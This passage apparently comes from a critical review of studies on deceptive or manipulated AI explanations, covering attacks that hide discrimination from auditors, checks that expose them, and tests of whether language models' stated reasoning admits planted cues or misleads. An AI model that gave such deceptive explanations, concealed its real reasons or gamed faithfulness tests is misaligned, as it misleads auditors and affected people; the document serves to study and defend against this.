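At the end, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for transparency, usefulness, satisfaction and other qualities. Most ratings did not differ significantly between manipulated and ordinary explanations. The main exception was the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI significantly more with LIME than with the manipulated explanations. This was also the task where the attack had only a borderline effect on fairness.

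Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. The survey is weak evidence for this, because it didn't ask people whether an explanation looked suspicious, nobody saw both a real and a manipulated version, and the reported comparisons don't include an equivalence test. The ratings do show that a company that monitored only user satisfaction would probably have missed the attack.

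The same technique could also help people. When the target was a statistical combination of the AI's recommendation and people's independent judgement, the manipulated explanations significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. These weights also began as random numbers, so an explanation can be uninformative about the model and still lead people to better decisions, depending on who chooses the target.

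### False labels with matching highlights

In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) showed people altered labels with accurate highlights for those labels, though the study is easy to misread as one about altered highlights. Their network classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right 87% of the time. In the deceptive cases, they displayed the opposite of the network's answer and used Grad-CAM to highlight the words that supported the altered label. One review called a film "enjoyable" but complained that an actor was "grossly miscast", so it contained words that could support either label.

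They define the fidelity of an explanation as

1 − ‖H* − H‖ / ‖H*‖,

where H is the set of highlights on the screen and H* is the set that a trusted method produces for the displayed label. In the deceptive cases H and H* are identical, so the score is a perfect 1. The formula takes the displayed label as given and never checks whether the network chose it.

Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept 140 after removing those who spent less than five seconds per question or gave the same answer every time. Each person saw 25 reviews, some with the network's real label and some with the false one, and rated how strongly they agreed that the classification was correct. The average rating was 3.74 out of 5 for real labels and 3.58 for false ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), so people were slightly better than chance at telling the two apart, but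 they still tended to agree with the false labels.

It is doubtful that the highlights were responsible. No group saw the false labels without highlights, so people may have agreed with the label alone. The averages also suggest that many participants weren't reading carefully. Most people can tell whether a film review is positive, so careful readers should have agreed strongly with most real labels and rejected most false ones. Some of the network's real labels were wrong, which would shrink the gap between the averages, but if 13% were wrong, correcting for this would widen the gap only from 0.16 to about 0.22.

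Schneider and colleagues altered highlights by removing selected words or multiplying the highlight scores by random amounts, then trained networks on labelled examples to recognise the deception. Accuracy rarely exceeded 60% for slight alterations, where guessing would give 50%, but rose above 90% for stronger ones. The paper's summary figure of more than 80% applies when the detector has enough knowledge of the subject, which here means labelled examples. Since people never judged the altered highlights, the study can't show that programs are better than people at spotting them.

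Another detector needed no labelled examples. It used 35 imitations of the suspect model, trained on that model's answers, and flagged the model if its explanations differed from the average by more than the imitations' explanations did. This caught strong alterations but missed weak ones, which were hard to tell from ordinary variation between models. The researchers also proved that some deception can't be detected without outside knowledge. For example, if a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with matching explanations, someone who doesn't know what a cat is can't find anything wrong.

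### Checks that could have caught the manipulation

In all four studies, the method of deception itself ensured a good score. Lakkaraju and Bastani's program searched for high fidelity, and Pruthi and colleagues' penalty directly reduced the attention that an auditor would measure. Li and Yin wrote the sign rule into their attack, while Schneider and colleagues' highlights matched the reference by design. A good score was therefore no evidence of honesty. A useful check has to measure something that the attacker can't improve without giving up the deception.

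| Study | Score that looked good | Check that should expose the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Bail rules | Agreement with the model on real defendants | Change only race or gender in real files and count the reversed decisions |
| Biographies | Little attention on gender words | Swap "she" and "he" throughout and run the network again |
| Income and three other tasks | Weights whose sum has the right sign | Change one feature at a time and compare the model's response with the weight |
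| Film reviews | Highlights that match the displayed label | Compare the displayed label with the network's own output |

The example of the 30-year-old man without a criminal record shows why the check on the bail rules would work. The misleading rules don't include race, so they give the same answer whether or not he is African American. The model gives different answers, so the rules must be wrong in one of the two cases. Schneider and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs differ in a single feature and get different decisions, an explanation can't hide that the feature matters. Such pairs may be rare in existing data, but an auditor who can run the model can create them.

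The weights in Li and Yin's study would very likely fail a feature-by-feature comparison, because the program selected them for their effect on people, without using the model.

All of these checks require running the model. A regulator can demand that, but a person who sees only a recommendation and some coloured bars cannot. None of the four studies tested its check on its own attack, so we can only predict how well the checks would work. An attacker who expected a particular check might also prepare for it.

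Changing the sensitive feature also fails to reveal discrimination through a stand-in feature. The university model in the study by Goyal and colleagues never received gender as an input, so changing gender alone would not have changed any decisions. Comparing acceptance rates would have exposed the problem. Among the applicants that participants saw, the model accepted 40% of women and 60% of men, a ratio of 0.67, well below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign. But a low ratio can have other causes, so the auditor would still have to find the feature responsible.

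An explanation can mislead people even when every statement in it is true, as in the bar-exam study by Correll and colleagues. Of the 28 people who saw the least material, 12 commented on problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Across all three groups, only three people identified even part of what the model used. An auditor could find which features reverse the most decisions when changed, here race and gender, and check whether the display identifies them as decisive, instead of checking each chart for accuracy.

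## When automatic scores report damage and people are not misled

An attack can ruin an explanation's score without changing anyone's judgement. People may miss the difference, spot the tampering, ignore the explanation, or read it and keep their own opinion. A study that finds no harm is reassuring only if we know which of these happened, because an attack that fails on one audience or task can succeed on another.

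### Shifts that people may not see

Top-k overlap gives no credit for a near miss, so a heatmap that moves by one column can score zero. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this makes explanations look more fragile than they are. Their revised score, LENS, accepts a match between pixels that are close together:

LENS = |A ∩ N_w(B)| / k

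A and B are the sets of the k strongest pixels before and after the change, and N_w(B) contains every pixel within w rows and w columns of a pixel in B. With w = 1, the heatmap that moved by one column scores 1.

The table gives their results for integrated gradients on normally trained networks. The attack is the Ghorbani and colleagues attack that targets the strongest pixels, and the noise has the same maximum size per pixel as the attack.

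| Pictures | Change to the input | Top-k overlap | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 28 by 28 pixels (w = 1) | Attack | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| | Random noise | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Flowers, 128 by 128 (w = 2) | Attack | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| | Random noise | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Everyday photographs, 227 by 227 (w = 3) | Attack | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| | Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 |

Once near misses counted, the attack did little more damage than random noise on the clothing pictures, but far more on the two sets of larger pictures. Kamath and colleagues conclude that explanations appear fragile because the scores are fragile. Their results support this only for small pictures and for random noise.

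A high LENS score is also easier to get by chance than a high overlap. If two unrelated maps each scatter 100 strong pixels at random over a 28-by-28 picture, their expected overlap is 0.13, but their expected LENS score is about 0.7. Real heatmaps bunch their strongest pixels together, which changes the figure, so researchers should report the score for maps of unrelated pictures as a baseline. Another variant spreads out the chosen pixels so that no two are close neighbours, which raises the score for attacked flower pictures to 0.96. But 1,000 pixels with 5-by-5 windows have a combined area of 25,000 pixels in a picture of only 16,384, so the score can hardly fall, whatever the attack does.

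The choice of score can reverse a conclusion about a defence. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its label when someone deliberately alters the picture. For integrated gradients under random noise, this training lowered top-k overlap from 0.26 to 0.19 but raised LENS from 0.71 to 0.80.

When Kamath and colleagues redesigned the attack to lower LENS directly, it became weaker by both measures. They suggest that a strong attack on LENS may need a different method, so a high LENS score could be partly due to the lack of a good attack.

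The researchers also surveyed people, which is the only direct test of whether LENS matches what people see. Participants saw a photograph of a flower with two unlabelled heatmaps, usually one from the original photograph and one from an altered copy. They could answer that both maps explained the picture well and were similar, that both explained it well but were dissimilar, that only one explained it well, or that neither did. The researchers counted only a preference for the original map in favour of top-k overlap. They counted a preference for the altered map, or either answer that both maps explained the picture well, in favour of LENS.

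By this rule, 70% and 81% of answers about attacked photographs favoured LENS, as did 94% of answers about noisy ones. The paper gives only percentages, but the smallest counts that fit are 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31. Someone choosing at random among the four counted answers would favour LENS 75% of the time, so the first two results are no evidence that LENS matches human vision, though the result for noise is more convincing. Answers that called the maps dissimilar also counted for LENS, even though the people who gave them had plainly seen a change.

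For one attacked photograph, more than half of the answers that favoured LENS were preferences for the altered map. Those people found the manipulated explanation more convincing than the real one, so their answers don't show that the attack was harmless. A better survey would include pairs of identical maps and ask only whether the two maps differ, then ask separately what each map shows about the network.

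A change that nobody sees can still matter if software uses the explanation. Suppose a lender's program writes refusal notices by listing the four largest weights, and the fourth and fifth largest are 0.21 and 0.20. An attack that swaps them would not visibly change a bar chart, but it would change one of the reasons the applicant receives. Top-k overlap with k = 4 measures this harm correctly.

### How people read heatmaps

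Automatic scores usually compare the raw values of an explanation, while people see a picture made from them. If a display colours only values above 0.5, an attack can reorder the values below that and sharply lower the rank correlation without changing the picture.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how much the display affects people's judgments of an explanation. They divided 90 people equally among three styles: a full heatmap, contour lines, and a mask that shows only the pixels above a threshold. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw nine versions of one Grad-CAM map with different display settings and picked those that captured the object well. For one picture of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted three of the masks made from the same Grad-CAM values.

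People also accepted maps that spilled over the edge of the object more readily than maps that covered too little of it. Both errors can produce the same overlap score. If an object fills 40 cells, a map of 80 cells that covers all of it has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a map of 20 cells that lies inside it. An attack that widens the highlighted region may therefore look less suspicious than one that shrinks it, even if both result in the same score. This is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues asked about overlap with the object and did not test attacks. Their participants were also more likely to accept maps with nearly all values close to the minimum or maximum, so an attacker could make a map more acceptable by increasing its contrast.

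### Noticing the altered input

An attack on a photograph can fail because people notice the alteration. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, using concepts as explanations. Their software looks for 45 concepts in a picture, one for each pair of ten classes. The concept for cats and dogs, for example, stands for whatever the two have in common. The software then checks whether the concepts it found fit the network's label.

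An attacker who wants only a wrong label can make a small change, with an average length of 0.31, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. Making the concepts fit the wrong label as well took an average length of 5.31, about 17 times as much.

Nanda and colleagues then asked online workers to find the altered pictures. Each survey had 25 participants, and there were 50 altered pictures of each kind. In one format, participants judged altered and original pictures one at a time. In the other, they saw both versions side by side and chose the altered one. They had unlimited time, and the pictures were eight times their original width and height. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in either format.

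| What the attack changes | Correct, one picture at a time | Correct, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| The label only | 49.8% | 58.8% |
| The label and the concepts | 85.0% | 95.7% |

People do better on pairs partly because two pictures give them more information. If they have no bias towards either answer, 85.0% on single pictures corresponds to a d′ of 2.07, which predicts about 93% on pairs. That doesn't explain the rise from 49.8% to 58.8%, because people who can't tell single pictures apart should still be guessing when they see two. Comparing with the original probably let people see changes they would otherwise have missed.

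These figures show that a formula alone cannot establish that a change is imperceptible. The same altered pictures were undetectable alone and slightly detectable beside the originals. Very different changes can also have the same length. These pictures have 3,072 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a length of 0.31 could mean that every value changes by 0.0056, which is a faint haze, or that a single value changes by 0.31, which may be a visible dot. Researchers who set a limit on length or software-measured similarity should show the results to viewers under the conditions in which a victim would see them.

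An attack that people detect 85% of the time may still be dangerous. The participants knew they were looking for alterations, whereas a doctor reading scans usually isn't. Someone who sees speckles may blame the camera and keep trusting the explanation. The amount of alteration needed also varied greatly between pictures (the standard deviation was 5.62, larger than the average), so an attacker who can choose the picture may find one that needs little. If only software processes the pictures, nobody sees the alterations. There is also nothing to see when a bank retrains its loan model to manipulate its explanations, because the applicants' files stay the same.

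The percentages apply only to this defence. They can't be used as detection rates for attacks on heatmaps, which may need much smaller or larger changes.

### Judging by the outputs

A corrupted explanation can't do much to mislead people who judge the system by something else. When Adebayo and colleagues asked people to rate whether dog-breed classifiers were ready to be sold, participants relied mainly on the labels the classifiers predicted. More than 80% of participants had experience with machine learning, so unfamiliarity with the technology probably doesn't account for this.

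The researchers tested a normal network and four problem cases: random training labels, a last layer reset to random numbers, misleading backgrounds in the training pictures, and breeds that the network had never seen. For the reset network and the unfamiliar breeds, the kind of heatmap made no significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.085 and 0.109). The difference was significant for the network with random labels, but its average ratings ranged only from 1.3 to 1.9 out of 5, so people rejected that network whichever kind of heatmap they saw.

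Heatmaps mattered much more for the sound network and the one trained on misleading backgrounds. The table shows average ratings with three kinds of heatmap. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Trained on misleading backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With the first two kinds of heatmap, people rated the sound network at least about one and a half points higher than the faulty one. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty network slightly higher. None of these heatmaps was manipulated, so the results can't show how an attack would have worked. They do suggest that people rely on the explanation when they can't judge a network from the labels alone, which is when a false explanation could do the most harm.

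Adebayo and colleagues warn that people may have relied on the labels because the task was about dogs, and most people can tell a pug from a Chihuahua. A regulator looking at 20 loan decisions can't see which refusals are wrong, so she has far more reason to depend on the weights. A null result from a study using dog pictures is therefore poor evidence about lending.

### Keeping to one's own answer

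People may also read an explanation and refuse to follow it. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested this with "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how the AI works. Eighty people each heard extracts from ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had finished first or last. They then saw the predictions of a simulated AI that was right half the time and could change their answers.

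Half of the participants saw only the predictions, while the other half also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. One explanation cited a line about thinking it was already too late as a sign of determination that would appeal to a wide audience.

| | Predictions only | With bogus explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People who switched to the AI's answer at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
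| Average share of disagreements in which people switched | 8% | 8% |
| The same, when the person had been right | 9% | 7% |
| Median trust score (−2 to 2) | −0.55 | −0.22 |

Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations (7 against 10), but the difference was not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.6). The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 25 percentage points fewer to 10 more. With 40 people per arm, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the bogus explanations raised the share who switched from 25% to about 54%, so it can't rule out a moderate harmful effect.

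The two groups also differed by chance before they saw the AI. The group with explanations spent longer on its first guesses and got 70% of them right, compared with 63% in the other group. Three people in the explanation group knew several of the songs. People with better answers have less reason to change them, which could explain the small difference in switching.

The trust scores suggest the opposite, but they come from only 31 people who chose to fill in the questionnaire. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, only two called them implausible without qualification. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI used only the artist, country and lyrics. Nobody pointed out the contradiction. It therefore seems that most people preferred their own taste in music and few saw through the explanations.

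Someone who ignores a bogus explanation out of confidence may accept one on a subject she knows less about, such as the stroke predictions that Sadeghi and colleagues used. Spillner and colleagues also suspect that giving a first answer made people more attached to it. People in both groups switched answers in only one disagreement in twelve, so any resistance caused by the explanations would have been hard to detect.

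The biographies study has a clearer case of people not being misled. All three students found the rival method of manipulating attention wholly unconvincing. After such a failure, an attacker can make the next explanation look better.

### How to tell the causes apart

The loan study can distinguish these causes by comparing three arms and asking staff, after their verdict, whether they suspected tampering. The invented figures below show how often staff approve the discriminatory model. In every case, an automatic score shows a large change in the weights, and 5% of staff who see the honest weights suspect tampering.

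| What happened | Decisions alone | Honest weights | Manipulated weights | Suspect tampering with manipulated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manipulation deceived staff | 60% | 20% | 55% | 5% |
| Minor weights moved, but sex stayed on top | 60% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Staff noticed something wrong | 60% | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| The weights had no influence on staff | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5% |

Comparing the first two arms shows whether the study could have detected deception at all. Staff who see honest weights with sex at the top should reject the model. If they don't, the manipulated weights had no rejection to prevent, and the null result can't be used to judge the attack. The researchers should then ask staff which entry had the largest weight. Those who can't say probably never read the weights, while those who can had some other reason for their verdict, such as confidence in their own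 reading of the files.

If honest weights change verdicts and manipulated ones have the same effect, a second test can show whether people see any difference between the two. New participants look at pairs of explanations, some of them identical, and say whether they differ. For an attack on photographs, another group should look for altered pictures, with and without the originals beside them. These tests need separate participants because they would make the staff in the main study suspicious.

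Equal approval rates also need an equivalence test. With 30 staff per arm and 20% approval in both, the test would not show equivalence within 15 percentage points.

Whatever the cause, the finding applies only to the people and software tested. An attack that leaves applicants' judgements unchanged may still mislead an auditor who compares exact weights, or a program that reads only the top four weights.

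## Testing explanations written by language models

Suppose the bank replaces its list of weights with a language model's explanation of each refusal: "You have been in your job for only two years, and people with short work histories default more often." The scores for heatmaps and weights don't fit such a sentence, because it contains no numbers to rank or add up. Comparing the words doesn't work either, because "a brief employment record" gives the same reason in different words, while replacing "short work histories" with "low incomes" changes the reason but few of the words.

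The sentence makes one claim about why the model refused and another about borrowers, and either can be false.

| | Short work histories do predict default | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| The model went by work history | The explanation is true | It accurately reports a bad reason |
| The model went by sex | It hides the real reason behind a true fact | It is false about both |

An auditor can test the claim about the model by changing applicants' files, and the claim about borrowers by checking repayment records. Neither test covers the explanation's wording. A citation or a sympathetic tone can make the same reason more convincing, and only a study with people can measure how much.

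*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model's stated reasons aren't guaranteed to be its real ones, and that asking for them may change its answer. An auditor should therefore ask for the answer and the reasons exactly as real users do. The paper concludes that existing fidelity tests don't suit these explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes validating such tests as an open problem, because each test relies on its own assumptions and the conclusions vary between tasks and models.

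### Checking whether the text mentions a planted cue

A common test plants a cue that changes the model's answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied this test to 12 openly available models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue and again with cues that favoured a randomly chosen wrong option. One cue was that a Stanford professor believed in that option. When the answer switched to the favoured option, Young counted the cue as influential. The score is

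mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all switched answers.

The acknowledgement rate was 69.7% over 10,276 switched answers, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In 2025 Chen and colleagues had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the increase doesn't show that the model's explanations disclosed its reasons more often than before.

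The loan model already has a suitable cue in the sex entry. An auditor can change only that entry, keep the files where the change reverses the decision, and count how many of their explanations mention sex.

The results depend heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. For the main figures, Young used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Young also used a more lenient procedure that searched for keywords such as "professor" and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

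| Cue | Single judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation" the model chose this option | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes in it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question mark it as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor cue has the highest rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. A model can mention the professor's view, set it aside and still give the professor's answer. Its reasoning then contains the keyword but doesn't acknowledge that the cue mattered. Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports 74.4% for the keyword search alone. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with keywords and panel (98.9%) but seventh with the single judge (68.3%), so a developer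 who chose the method after seeing the results could pick the one that ranked its model higher.

The auditor also has to decide whether to score the model's reasoning or its final answer. In a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers (93.0% and 0.0% for GPT-OSS-120B). Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it in the answer. However, the prompt instructed them to select exactly one option, and a very short answer would omit the cue even if the model was not suppressing it. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually gets no warning.

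Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the cue, since Young ran each version of a question only once and adding any text can change an answer. An explanation that leaves out a cue that didn't affect the answer is correct, yet it lowers the score. Running the questions again with a neutral extra sentence would show how often answers switch without the cue.

A developer can also pass the test without making explanations more honest in general. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a model inside its "removal wrapper" gets a perfect mention rate of 1 if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and a helper model correctly recognises whether the explanation credits the cue. The proof covers only planted cues, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model gives its real reasons for ordinary answers.

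### Checking whether the text predicts other answers

Planted cues become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores them never switches. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. A second language model sees a question, the first model's answer and an altered question, and predicts the answer to the altered question with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

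NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain and A is the accuracy of the predictions.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. They took most of the altered questions from real datasets and allowed at most two features to differ. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%.

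Most of that gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. In all five families, the replacement explanations kept 88% to 95% of the original gain. A model can't report what happened inside another model, so the predictors must mostly have benefited from a sensible account of how such cases are decided. Mayne and colleagues see the remaining few points as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such knowledge in two small models, where a model trained to predict the other's behaviour did as well as one trained to predict its own.

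A positive average can also hide an omission that matters to a regulator. In the invented example below, the loan model uses both work history and sex, but its explanation mentions only work history.

| Altered files | Correct predictions without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 that differ in work history | 72 | 81 |
| 10 that differ only in sex | 5 | 0 |
| All 100 | 77 | 81 |

NSG is 0.04/0.23, or 17%. This would fall within the range of the real models, even though the explanation makes every prediction about sex wrong. An auditor should report the score for the forbidden feature separately.

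Mayne and colleagues found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models were wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove straight on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. This example isn't typical of the whole set. In the income task, changing sex, race or age did not make highly misleading explanations more likely, while changing education or occupation did. The researchers did not test models trained to conceal their reasons, and they acknowledge that such models might behave differently.

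Karvonen and colleagues look for causes that nobody planted. Their software collects odd behaviour from ordinary conversations, edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses to each version. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, answering 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After the software renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 responses. An explanation would therefore have passed this test if it attributed the mistake to the parameter names, but not if it attributed it to the arithmetic.

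This approach avoids the narrowness of planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 points with planted cues but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. They also trained models to explain themselves in free text and found that the explanations helped weak predictor models but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

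The tests give conflicting results on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checks whether the changes that a model proposes to its input reverse its own prediction. The share that did rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found steady improvement with size in one family of models but no clear trend among the commercial ones. In Young's data, size explained only 7% of the variation in mention rates. The studies tested different models and also measured different properties.

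### Asking a language model how convincing the text is

Researchers also ask language models to rate explanations directly. Before showing explanations to participants, Fan and colleagues had a small model, Gemma-3-4B, play an average person without expertise and rate its trust in each explanation from 1 to 7. They removed the lowest-rated explanations after a manual check. Gemma-3-4B and another small model, Mistral-7B, checked whether each text followed its assigned framing, such as a neutral tone with citations.

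To test these ratings, the researchers annotated 756 explanations by hand and calculated Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.816 for following the framing and 0.823 for quality. Agreement this high means the models could replace the annotators in sorting texts, but the annotators were not the people the attack was meant to mislead. Participants may believe one explanation and see through another, even if both deserve a 6 for quality. Fan and colleagues had trust ratings from participants for the same kinds of text, but they don't report how well the model's ratings predicted participants' trust.

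A similar problem affects an analysis in a 2024 preprint by Danry and colleagues, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. They used GPT-4 to split explanations into separate claims and estimate how likely people were to believe each one. They call the result "perceived truthfulness", although it is a model's estimate of perception.

### Persuasive defences of wrong exam answers

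Fan and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to measure how the wording of an explanation affects trust. They recruited 205 people from an American university and an online marketplace. Each person saw 40 exam questions in random order, 10 with a correct answer and a valid explanation and 30 with a wrong answer and a persuasive one. The language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote the explanations, which were two to five sentences long, and the survey software randomly assigned each one a combination of reasoning form, evidence type, tone and layout.

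The paper's sample question is what keeps food out of the airway during swallowing. The displayed answer is "upward movement of the epiglottis", although the epiglottis folds downwards. The explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid, cites a physiology textbook with its ISBN and reassures readers by saying that biology can feel overwhelming.

After each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for the rating.

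| Reason for the rating | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, right answers | Share of ratings, wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | 65.0% / 64.5% |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | 19.9% / 24.6% |
| Their attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | 14.4% / 10.6% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a persuasive explanation can't tell that the answer is wrong, while people who rely on their own knowledge are better protected. They describe the trust gap as positive, but their own formula gives a slightly negative gap among people who credited the explanation.

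These figures can't show what the attack achieved, because the study tested only two of the four conditions in a two-by-two design. A plain defence of the same wrong answers might also have scored about 4.5.

The outcome is self-reported, and on the sample screen participants rate their trust in the explanation, not in the answer. Someone could give a clear, well-argued text a 6 and still choose a different option.

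The near-equality of 4.53 and 4.59 is weaker evidence than it looks. The lack of a significant difference (p = 0.253) doesn't prove that they are equal, although the 95% confidence interval, from −0.05 to 0.18, would support near-equality if the researchers had set a margin of 0.2 beforehand. But the interval covers only ratings that people attributed to the explanation, so it may leave out people who spotted a mistake and relied on their own knowledge. Across all ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones.

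Even that overall gap depends on the mix of subjects. About 63% of the ratings of right answers came from medicine and biology, business, and the physical sciences, compared with 53% for wrong answers. Giving all six subject areas equal weight increases the gap to about 0.45.

The main text treats each rating as independent. The regression behind 4.53 and 4.59 allows for repeated ratings by the same person, but the tests for separate subjects do not. This matters for the most alarming results, in which people trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56). If the true standard errors were twice as large, the business result would still be significant, but the medicine and biology result would not. In politics and history, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.71 against 5.00).

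Difficulty may explain part of this pattern. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, it was 4.73 for wrong answers and 4.53 for right ones, and this reversal remains in an analysis that accounts for repeated ratings. People evidently noticed errors when they knew the subject. But plain explanations of wrong answers might have produced the same pattern, so these results don't prove that persuasive wording caused the reversal.

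The random assignment of framings gives better evidence about the effect of wording. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. The ranking of the 126 combinations is much less reliable. The best one appeared to raise trust by 0.91 points compared with right answers, but if the ratings were spread evenly, each combination would have only about 45 ratings of wrong answers and 15 of right ones. With samples that small, the top combination would show a gap of about one point by chance even if all 126 were equally effective.

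Fan and colleagues also report that trust falls from 4.1 after one detected attack to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. They count any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, so someone who distrusts everything will produce long runs of detections followed by another low rating, whether or not they learned anything from the attacks. To show an effect of experience, the researchers would have to compare each person's ratings with that person's earlier ones.

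### False explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured belief in a claim instead of trust in a text. In the study, 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw AI feedback and could revise their answer. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

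The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either a bare label, such as "This is true", or a label with an explanation written by GPT-3. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In the deceptive explanation, GPT-3 wrote that the headline was true because the organisation was planning a nationwide bus tour.

| Effect on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
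|---|---|---|
| A false label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when an explanation came with it | +0.32 (p = 0.009) | −0.72 (p = 0.0001) |

Explanations made the deception more effective, but the label did about 70% of the work.

The effect sizes are uncertain because they come from a regression with interaction terms, and the figures for true headlines may be differences from the effects on false ones. In that case, the label would have lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.0 point and the explanation by a further 0.4, and the label's share would be almost the same. The analysis also assumes all 11,780 ratings are independent. The effect of 0.32 would lose significance if its standard error were a third larger.

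Danry and colleagues report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and it favours deception. Someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only 1 point after an honest explanation but down by 3 after a deceptive one, so the larger changes may reflect the room people had to move rather than more persuasive text. A fairer comparison would express each change as a share of the distance available.

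The researchers call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label is correct. An explanation that cites a bus tour, for example, doesn't guarantee that anyone announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). This difference is about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation, so invalid explanations may have added little to the effect of the false label.

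However, the study used only 28 headlines, each with a single deceptive explanation that was either valid or invalid. If half of the headlines were false and half of their explanations valid, the comparison uses about seven headlines of each kind. The headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe to begin with. With true headlines, the estimate was −0.31 (p = 0.13), which, if the effect is real, means that invalid explanations misled people slightly more. Writing both a valid and an invalid explanation for each headline would separate the effect of validity from that of the headline. Training people in logic is a reasonable idea for a defence, but this study has not tested it.

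Neither study tested what participants knew, and their findings about self-reported knowledge seem to conflict. In the exam study, people who said they relied on their own knowledge were best at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In the headline study, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation (p = 0.02). But Danry and colleagues asked about knowledge in the headline study after showing the feedback, so a detailed false explanation could have made people feel well informed.

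| | Fan and colleagues | Danry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people reported | Trust in the explanation | Belief in the headline, before and after |
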